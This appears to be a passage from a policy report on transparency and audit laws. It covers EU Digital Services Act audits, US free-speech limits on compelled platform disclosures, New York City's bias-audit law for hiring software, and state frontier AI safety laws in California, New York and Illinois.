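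KPMG reported that auditors' conclusions on transparency reporting improved significantly in 2025. The first reports on the common template came after that round, so the two findings do not directly conflict, but they suggest that auditors should routinely compare the two sources. The European Commission discussed both with platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

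### Researchers' access to data

Studies like this one depend on data that companies must make public. Other data has been harder to get, and auditors have done little to test access to it. In 2024, EY's audit of Facebook and KPMG's audit of TikTok both left out Article 40(12), the provision on access to public data. In 2025, no auditor reached a negative conclusion on any part of Article 40, which KPMG attributed partly to limited testing and continuing investigations. The 2025 reports appeared just before the Commission fined X, in part for restricting researchers' access.

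An auditor could easily test the duty to give researchers access to data by asking several university teams to apply for it and record how long each platform took, what it refused and why. Researchers' complaints would also be a good starting point.

### Audit capture and the proposed remedies

The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned of audit capture in 2021, while the Act was still a proposal, because a few very large companies would be hiring from a small pool of auditors. X's change of auditor is consistent with this concern, but it does not prove that anyone softened a finding to keep a client. EY and KPMG left the same kinds of gaps in their audits of companies that have kept them on, and the reasons they gave concern evidence and professional standards. Caution about liability could lead to much the same reports as a wish to please the client.

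If auditors are mainly cautious, clearer instructions should help. Holznagel wants auditors to stop skipping duties under investigation, state what they think each provision requires, test more, and invite evidence from outside groups. The Commission could press for this by treating a poor audit as the platform's own breach of Article 37, questioning whether an auditor is qualified, or revising the Delegated Regulation. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues would add a review by legally trained reviewers of content samples for each risk, taken before moderation to show what people try to post and after it to show what the platform misses.

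If the main problem is that auditors depend on the companies they audit, better instructions will not be enough. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms, publicly funded audit bodies and adversarial audits as options that have received too little attention. Rotation would help only if someone other than the company chose the next auditor, as X's choice of auditor has shown. The Gujarat experiment combined random assignment of auditors with payment from a central pool and repeat checks. The EU already has a way to collect money for such a pool, because very large services pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee. But Article 37 makes the company responsible for arranging its audit, so this reform would probably require amending the Act.

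The Commission has already tried an arrangement closer to this with AliExpress, which made binding five-year commitments on other parts of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*, the company must report to an independent monitoring trustee, who gives the Commission an opinion on its progress and reports any anomaly. The trustee checks specific promises, which is much easier than judging whether a company has assessed its risks diligently.

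The Act may soon be open to change. On 4 December 2026 the European Commission asked for evidence for an evaluation of the Act that it aims to complete by November 2027. Its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists several provisions that the evaluation will cover, including complaint systems, out-of-court disputes and codes of conduct. The audits are not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and anyone can raise them until 22 January 2027.

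## Compelled reports and free speech in the United States

An American law that copied the EU's risk assessments and audits would probably face a free-speech lawsuit as soon as it passed. The First Amendment can bar the government from compelling speech as well as from suppressing it. Whether a court upholds a reporting requirement depends largely on what the company must disclose. Requiring a company to report its number of workplace injuries raises few problems, but the government may be unable to require its opinion about what counts as hate speech.

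### The constitutional test

When a law dictates what someone must say, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. Judge Milan Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, explains that to pass, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If a less restrictive law would serve that interest, the legislature has to use that one.

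Commercial speech, such as advertising, has less protection than other speech. The Supreme Court made the most important exception to the rule against compelled speech in *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe other expenses. The Court held that the state could make him add this because an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving out such facts.

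| What the company must say | Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, uncontroversial commercial information | *Zauderer* | A reasonable link to an adequate public interest |
| Other commercial speech | Intermediate scrutiny | Evidence that the law will materially reduce a real harm |
| Opinions and other non-commercial speech | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |

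Courts disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends. Some judges would confine it to correcting misleading advertisements. In 2014, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. applied it to meat labels showing where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered.

Courts have had even more trouble with the word "uncontroversial." Judges Randolph and Srinivasan (2015) argued over its meaning in *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al*, a case about minerals from the Congo region. Randolph, writing for the majority, cited an old order against advertisements claiming that eating eggs did not raise blood cholesterol. A court had upheld the order, but by 2015 a federal advisory committee had found no appreciable link between cholesterol in food and cholesterol in the blood.

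### The conflict minerals label

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that also created the mine-safety disclosures, requires companies to report on their use of tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) make money from these minerals, for example by taxing miners, and Congress hoped that disclosure would reduce this income. According to *Conflict Minerals* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a company that reports to the SEC must find out whether its products need any of the four minerals and, if so, ask where they came from. If they may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, the company must trace the supply chain and file a further report.

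The original rule also required an independent audit of some of these reports. If a company could not show that a product was conflict free, it had to state in its report and on its website that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The SEC expected initial compliance to cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion.

Business groups sued. They accepted that companies could be made to investigate their minerals and list the affected products, and they limited their free-speech claim to the required wording. The appeals court in Washington ruled for them in 2014 and reaffirmed its decision in August 2015 by two votes to one.

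Randolph wrote that "conflict free" was a metaphor that conveyed moral responsibility for a war. The label, he said, forced a company "to confess blood on its hands", even if the company condemned the fighting and denied that it was to blame. He also held that *Zauderer* covered only advertisements and labels at the point of sale, not yearly reports on a website. He added that the rule would fail even under *Zauderer*, because the idea that it would help the Congo was "entirely unproven".

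Srinivasan replied in his dissent that the phrase had a precise legal definition and that a company could add any explanation it liked. The law can require sellers to disclose calorie counts, even though high counts also embarrass them. He found it strange to review a yearly web page more strictly than a warning on every package, when most companies would much rather publish the web page. Randolph answered that the oddity came from the earlier ruling on meat labels, but that does not make the result more sensible.

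### How the audits disappeared

The court struck down only the label, but the SEC's response weakened the rest of the rule. In April 2014, SEC staff announced that companies did not have to label their products for the time being, and needed an audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". In 2017, the staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out their due diligence. This guidance does not bind the SEC's commissioners, but it was still in place in 2024.

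Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, seven included an independent audit. GAO examined a random sample of 100 filings and found none that called a product conflict free. Companies had little reason to make that claim, because it would have required them to get an audit.

The filings were not very informative either. GAO estimates that 62% of the companies that carried out due diligence could not determine where their minerals came from. Only 15% could tell whether the minerals had financed armed groups, and all of those reported that the minerals had not. Yet a 2023 survey by the International Peace Information Service, a research organisation, found armed groups at 29% of mines.

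Some private auditing continues further up the supply chain. About 79% of companies used information from programmes that audit smelters and refiners, the relatively few plants that process the minerals. But the programmes often withhold the countries of origin because smelters treat their sources as commercial secrets. Global Witness, a campaign group, reported in 2022 that the most widely used scheme for tracing minerals from the mine had let minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, carry tags from approved ones.

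### Violence in the Congo

GAO used data from 2004 to 2022 to compare the parts of eastern Congo that the rule was likely to affect most with parts it was likely to affect less. It found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence, but the rule was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines. Gold is easier to smuggle and harder to trace than the other three minerals, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets that the American rule does not cover. Armed groups may therefore have moved from other mines to fight over gold. Research that GAO cites also suggests that miners lost work because of the law, which may have made joining an armed group more attractive.

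These findings only partly support Randolph's doubts. GAO studied a rule with no compulsory label, weak enforcement and almost no audits, so its results cannot show what the full version would have done. The SEC disputed some of the findings and methods. Experts also told GAO they would not expect a disclosure rule alone to end a conflict with so many causes, including the involvement of neighbouring countries.

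The rule did lead companies to learn more about their suppliers. Tracing schemes gave armed groups fewer chances to profit from tantalum, tin and tungsten, but the groups could switch to gold. Abuse on a platform could likewise move to parts of the service that a reporting duty doesn't cover, such as private groups, while the published figures improve.

### What California asked platforms to report

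California passed AB 587 in 2022. It required social media companies with yearly revenue of at least $100 million to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether their terms of service defined each of these categories and, if so, how:

- hate speech or racism
- extremism or radicalization
- disinformation or misinformation
- harassment
- foreign political interference
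- controlled substance distribution, which the legislature added later

They also had to describe their policies on each category and give detailed figures, including how many posts they had flagged and acted on, how many people had seen the posts before they acted, and how often users had appealed and won. Leaving out or misstating important information could cost them up to $15,000 per violation per day.

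X sued in September 2023. The first judge refused to block the law because a platform with no definition of hate speech could report that it had none. He treated the reports as factual descriptions of existing policies and applied *Zauderer*. Critics thought this stretched *Zauderer*, a case about lawyers' fees, much too far. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, called the facts of the two cases "radically different".

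The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision in September 2024. Judge Smith accepted that a platform's terms of service might be commercial speech, but not that its opinions about them were. To define misinformation, a company may have to decide whether posts alleging election fraud count. Smith also worried that under the state's argument, which treated any information that might influence users as commercial, a state could make platforms disclose their managers' political affiliations. California did not argue that the law could pass strict scrutiny.

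The court blocked the requirement to report figures as well as the requirement to report definitions, because companies had to sort the figures into the same categories. A number can therefore count as protected opinion if a company has to make a contested judgement to produce it.

Smith suggested two milder duties. A platform could disclose whether it moderates a category of content without defining the category, or it could publish a sample of removed posts without giving its reasons. The sample would be useful because outsiders could look for obvious mistakes, though they would have to guess which rule the platform had applied. Smith declined to say whether either duty would be constitutional. The law professor Eric Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, objected that the two duties were not real alternatives if they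 might be unconstitutional too.

### What the settlement left

California settled in early 2025. According to Courthouse News, it accepted that the three provisions on content categories violated the First Amendment and agreed to pay X almost $350,000 in legal fees. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the court made the settlement final that March.

Platforms still have to file their terms of service, report changes, and explain in general how they enforce their rules. They must also list any languages in which they offer their service but not their terms. At the invented platform, that list might show that speakers of the minority language can't read the rules, but not that they lose accounts by mistake four times as often.

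The Washington Examiner's *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed* quotes the law's sponsor, Jesse Gabriel, as disappointed but glad that "important provisions" remained. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, Goldman called what was left "basically a smoldering wreck" and expected companies to water down their disclosures. Goldman is a committed opponent of such laws, but the remaining reports do seem to be of little use, since most large platforms already publish their terms.

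### Risk assessments and general statistics

California's children's design code, also passed in 2022, required something closer to the EU's risk assessments. Before launching a service that children were likely to use, a company had to assess how the design might harm them, including by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. The Ninth Circuit kept this duty blocked in August 2024, less than three weeks before its ruling for X. The court objected that companies would have to give opinions on what content might harm children and then act as the state's censors.

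The court ruled against the design code assessments even though they were confidential and went to the attorney general only on request. The EU's duty to assess risks to public debate would probably be even harder to defend in an American court, because it concerns political speech more directly. The court suggested that California could have asked about data practices and product design without referring to harmful content. A report on whether strangers can message a child's account by default would fit that description.

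Texas and Florida had more success with general disclosure rules. Both states passed laws in 2021 mainly to stop platforms from removing conservative posts. Texas governor Greg Abbott described a "dangerous movement" among social media companies to silence conservative views (Fortune, 2024). The laws also required platforms to disclose their moderation standards, and Texas required high-level statistics. Two appeals courts applied *Zauderer* in 2022 and mostly accepted these requirements. The court in the Florida case blocked a duty to give users a thorough explanation of each removal, which it considered too burdensome.

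The Supreme Court set aside both judgments in July 2024 on other grounds, so neither settles the matter. Smith still distinguished the two laws from California's because their disclosure rules did not single out controversial kinds of content. On that reasoning, a state may be able to require a platform to report how many posts it removed in total, but not how many it removed as misinformation.

### New York reaches the opposite result

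New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act covers almost the same subjects as AB 587. The Jerusalem Post's *Judge rejects Musk's X lawsuit over New York hate speech law* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024 and that it applies to social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue. X also challenged this law, and a judge rejected the lawsuit.

Judge John Cronan of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed the case on 26 August 2026. Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech law* (2026) reports that he considered the required information "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to helping people choose which social media to use. He wrote that businesses always use judgement in deciding what to offer, and gave Burger King's higher-calorie food as an example. The comparison suggests that a report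 can be factual even when the policy it describes reflects an opinion.

Cronan and Smith disagree about much the same kind of report, and neither ruling binds courts in the other's region. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has not settled the question. For now, New York can demand information from X that California has agreed not to seek. If New York publishes the reports, Californians can read them too.

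A separate New York law, on "hateful conduct", is before the Second Circuit. The legal blogger Eugene Volokh and the video site Rumble argued that it forced platforms to adopt the state's definition of the term. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026), the state's highest court concluded in June 2026 that companies do not have to follow that definition. This reading makes the law easier to defend but requires less of platforms.

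### Reports as pressure on lawful speech

Opponents of these laws think the reports are an indirect way to control speech. The free-speech group FIRE (2024) argued in its brief against AB 587 that the First Amendment "equates compelled speech with censorship". The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supported X, objected in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that the law interfered with platforms' editorial judgement.

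The pressure could work even if no official ordered a platform to remove a post. If an attorney general reads that a platform took down only 5% of the posts it had flagged as misinformation, the official can criticise the company in public and look for omissions in its report that might justify a fine. The company may find it easiest to remove more posts, even though they are legal and the state could not have banned them. Smith noted that platforms would face a backlash however they moderated, but he gave no weight to what state officials had intended.

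This objection is strongest when the law itself chooses the controversial topics. It applies whichever party is in power. An official who thought platforms removed too many conservative posts could use the same figures to demand fewer removals.

### The danger to ordinary disclosure

Strict review also has drawbacks. Srinivasan listed calorie counts, countries of origin and financial reports among the many disclosures that nobody regards as a serious threat to free speech. But almost any of them can become controversial if a company dislikes what it implies. If such controversy were enough to trigger strict scrutiny, businesses could challenge disclosures that protect customers' health or savings.

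Randolph's demand for evidence is also hard to meet, because legislators can seldom prove that a new disclosure will work before anyone has tried it. Economists could measure the effect of publicising mine-safety citations only after companies had been doing it for several years. A court that required such proof in advance might have blocked one of the few disclosure duties now supported by good evidence.

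But if courts accepted every disclosure that a legislature called factual, the government could force companies to state its opinions. The manufacturers in the conflict minerals case warned that a state could define "fair trade" and then force companies to declare that their products were not fair trade. Srinivasan's approach is more convincing for a product's origin or contents, where a reader can check the statement against a definition, than for misinformation, where most of the dispute is over the definition itself.

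### Which reports and audits could survive

The safest disclosures to require are facts about a product, such as its ingredients, price or known physical dangers. For a platform, the nearest equivalents are the text of its rules, the total number of suspensions and successful appeals, the time it takes to answer complaints, and the number of moderators who speak each language. Most of these would help an auditor and require no political opinion. A requirement to report figures on child sexual abuse material should also be easier to defend than one covering hate speech, because the material is illegal and the platform does not have to take a position on a public controversy.

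Rules on political advertising may survive free speech challenges where they concern who paid for what. Goldman lists a ruling that made Facebook comply with Washington State's political advertising law, though such laws are usually justified separately by the public's interest in fair elections.

Confidential filing reduces the risk of a public backlash. But it does not make a duty to give opinions constitutional, as the design code ruling showed, and the attorney general can still put pressure on companies privately. Confidentiality is more likely to help justify a duty to submit records that a company already keeps, such as a log of account closures. Laws that require AI developers to assess catastrophic risks may raise similar questions, although a description of a security test is closer to a product-safety fact than a definition of extremism is.

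A company can also agree to requirements that a legislature could not easily impose. Facebook accepted outside privacy assessments to settle the FTC's case, so the agency did not need a new law to require them. Settlements like this are possible only after an alleged violation, and only if the company prefers the assessments to a trial.

Audits would be easier to defend against a free speech challenge if they checked a platform's numbers rather than its views. An American auditor could check whether a company's published suspension totals match its records, which would catch mismatches like those in the EU's moderation data. The sampling that would reveal the gap at the invented platform should also be easier to defend, because reviewers would apply the platform's own rules and the state would not have to define any category of speech.

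## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City already requires audits that consist almost entirely of numbers, although they cover hiring software, not platforms. Its Local Law 144 applies only when an employer uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law gives auditors a much clearer measure than EU auditors have, but employers can easily conclude that it does not apply to them, and for at least two years the city did little to check.

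### What employers must do

The city passed the law in late 2021. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, enforcement began on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability.

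Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. The law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation.

The law makes employers responsible for the audit, although most of them rent the software from vendors. A city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over vendors based elsewhere. As a result, the employer and its auditor often can't see how the software works.

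### The impact ratio

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 40 of the men and 24 of the women. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The men's ratio is 1, and the women's is 24% ÷ 40%, or 0.6. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software. Rejected applicants would have to rely on other discrimination laws.

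The ratio also does not show whether the software is valid, that is, whether it picks people who would do the job well. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 even though it would be useless for hiring. A ratio of 0.6 does not prove that the software is unfair either, because a smaller share of the women may have held a licence that the job requires.

The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not disability, pregnancy or age. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reached its first settlement over bias in hiring software. The software had automatically rejected older applicants, a form of bias that a New York audit would not have tested for.

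When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Employers often use a much higher cutoff, which can produce a very different result. In this invented example, the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores.

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
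| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Invited to an interview | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The employer would publish the 1.0.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

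Missing data makes many of the other ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out. Suppose the software selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 36 in 150, or 24%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.4.

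Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data from few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. In some cases, auditors generated random scores, so the resulting ratios provided no information about the software.

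The law sets no standard for passing or failing a tool, but one auditor still declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Such declarations create a clear risk of audit-washing.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

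This may not be mass disobedience, because the law covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two employers use the same software to score applicants. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, and experience and a written test 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each, so it does not. An applicant could not tell the two employers apart, and each employer judges for itself whether it needs an audit.

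When outsiders cannot find an employer's audit, they cannot tell why, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The employer may use no such software, or may have decided that its software is not covered. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have posted the report somewhere obscure, or may have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues could therefore count the employers that had complied, but not those that had broken the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

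Some employers probably hid bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits the students found, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

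### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

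These included doubts about the auditors' independence, their data and where companies had posted the results, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a firm that sells these bias audits. The 32 companies came from lists that outside researchers had made of employers with published audits. The city's weak review therefore covered only companies that had visibly tried to comply, and not the hundreds of employers that had published nothing.

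The department mostly waited for complaints. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received two complaints during the two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

If real callers were misrouted at the same rate, two complaints would represent about eight attempts, so misrouting can't be the main reason there were so few. More likely, few people knew they had anything to complain about. People rejected by software seldom learn why, and an employer that ignores the law does not send the notice that would tell them.

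In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's then head told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She promised an "education-first approach". The city's technology office was available to help, but the Comptroller found that the department had rarely asked it to.

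The department replied to the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits, and accepted one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the changes it accepted, because complaints are unlikely to expose an employer that publishes nothing.

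### What the city changed in 2026

When Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026, he appointed Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the FTC, to lead the department. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

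The department's early cases under Levine concerned other laws. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), an April briefing, covers actions over delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies, but none over hiring software. In one settlement, a delivery platform agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 workers whose accounts it had allegedly closed wrongfully. The department can evidently act against a harmful pattern across thousands of decisions when it has the staff and the will.

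It has probably not done the same for Local Law 144. In August, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still telling employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. In October, Levine presented an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

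New legislation has so far done little to close the gaps. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change private employers' duties. A bill introduced in May would create an AI office inside the department to take complaints and recommend enforcement. Applicants would have a clearer place to complain, but would still need to know that software had rejected them.

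### The case for employers and vendors

Employers have good reason to fear publishing their audit results. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.7 complies with the city's law, but it may also give the EEOC or a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence against it. No federal rule protects an employer for disclosing the ratio. Wright and colleagues think lawyers may reasonably advise a client that a city fine is a smaller risk than publication.

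The law also covers only software. Human recruiters can be biased too, but nobody has to publish their impact ratios. A candidate who sees a tool's ratio of 0.75 and asks for a human reviewer might be treated worse by the reviewer than by the tool.

Vendors can add that they do not control how a customer uses a score. One employer may interview half the applicants and another only the top 10%, so the same software can produce very different ratios. Pooling data also makes sense because a small employer may hire too few people for the statistics to mean much. Some auditing firms also see faults in the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate these audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* reports problems with the data requirements, the choice of groups and the measures.

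*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) found that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools even without enforcement. Dropping the tools removes the risk of biased software, but makes hiring fairer only if whatever replaces them is less biased.

Other states have avoided compulsory audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect, and has required them to give notice that they use it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires only notices. It also lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

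### One decision or the whole company

Tying the audit to hiring decisions gave New York a measure that outsiders can check. Two auditors with the same data should get nearly the same ratio, although auditors have sometimes disagreed about which group to compare against. But tying the audit to hiring decisions also lets employers avoid it by giving the software slightly less weight in those decisions, or by claiming to.

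The EU's Digital Services Act places duties on the whole company and covers a platform because of its size, so the platform can't avoid them by arguing that a human made the final decision. But the test is vaguer than New York's, since EU auditors must judge whether a company's measures against broad risks are reasonable and effective.

A company-wide duty can also reveal harm that builds up across decisions. Suppose an employer uses three tools in turn, to sort applications, score a test and rate a video interview, and each has an impact ratio of 0.85 for women. An auditor who examined each tool separately would find every ratio above 0.8, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61.

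New York's measure would not transfer easily to platforms either. At the invented platform, 99.5% of accounts in group A and 98% in group B are not wrongly suspended. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a ratio of about 0.98, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, even though accounts in group B are four times as likely to be wrongly suspended. For rare harms, an auditor has to compare the rates of harm directly.

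Lawmakers could keep the law's clear measure while leaving employers fewer ways to avoid the law. Wright and colleagues propose covering any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. The city could go further and require every large employer to declare which hiring software it uses, or that it uses none. An inspector could then check that declaration against the employer's contracts with vendors.

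## Reporting and audit laws for developers of advanced AI

New York City's hiring law puts the duty to audit on the employers that use the software, but three American states have instead placed duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027, though the yearly independent audits under SB 315 don't start until 2028.

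The three laws mostly require a developer to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. In its first year, California's law did not cover the incidents that caused the most public alarm.

### The three laws

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the three laws share a core template. All of them apply to frontier developers, companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about new models and report incidents, but the clauses on fines for breaking these duties mention only large developers.

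The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Harm spread over many separate incidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice to a million people one at a time, would not count.

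With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
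| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| Special whistleblower protection | Staff who handle critical safety risks | None in the Act | Staff who handle critical safety risks |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
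| State's first summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

New York nearly adopted California's 15-day deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed it, with the count starting only once a company was certain an incident had happened, but legislators restored the stricter rule, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The starting point may matter more than the number of days, because a company that doesn't have to report until it is certain can take its time investigating. All three laws require a company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

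New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Each state will publish a list of registered developers, so outsiders will be able to see which ones accept that the law covers them. This partly avoids New York City's problem of "null compliance".

California's whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their complaints. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported criticism that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who found a concealed incident would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois protects the same kinds of employees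 and also lets them report to its emergency management agency.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with just enough revenue to count as large. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, even a $3 million fine is only 0.015%. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of revenue.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

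The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to perform "an independent audit of compliance". The auditor must have experience working with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the audit's result.

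These conditions resemble the EU's and have the same weakness, since the developer chooses the auditor and can rehire a lenient one. Illinois has neither the random assignment nor the re-checks used in Gujarat, and unlike the EU, it sets no limit on how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the part of the Act on frameworks and transparency reports. General auditing standards describe how to gather evidence but don't set an acceptable level of risk from an AI model. The audit doesn't directly cover the duty to report incidents, although the auditor would presumably look at the developer's procedures for handling them.

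Auditors must have access to all the material they reasonably need, but the developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking to protect secrets. These restrictions are understandable for material that would help someone steal a model, but an auditor without notes may find it hard to defend a critical finding.

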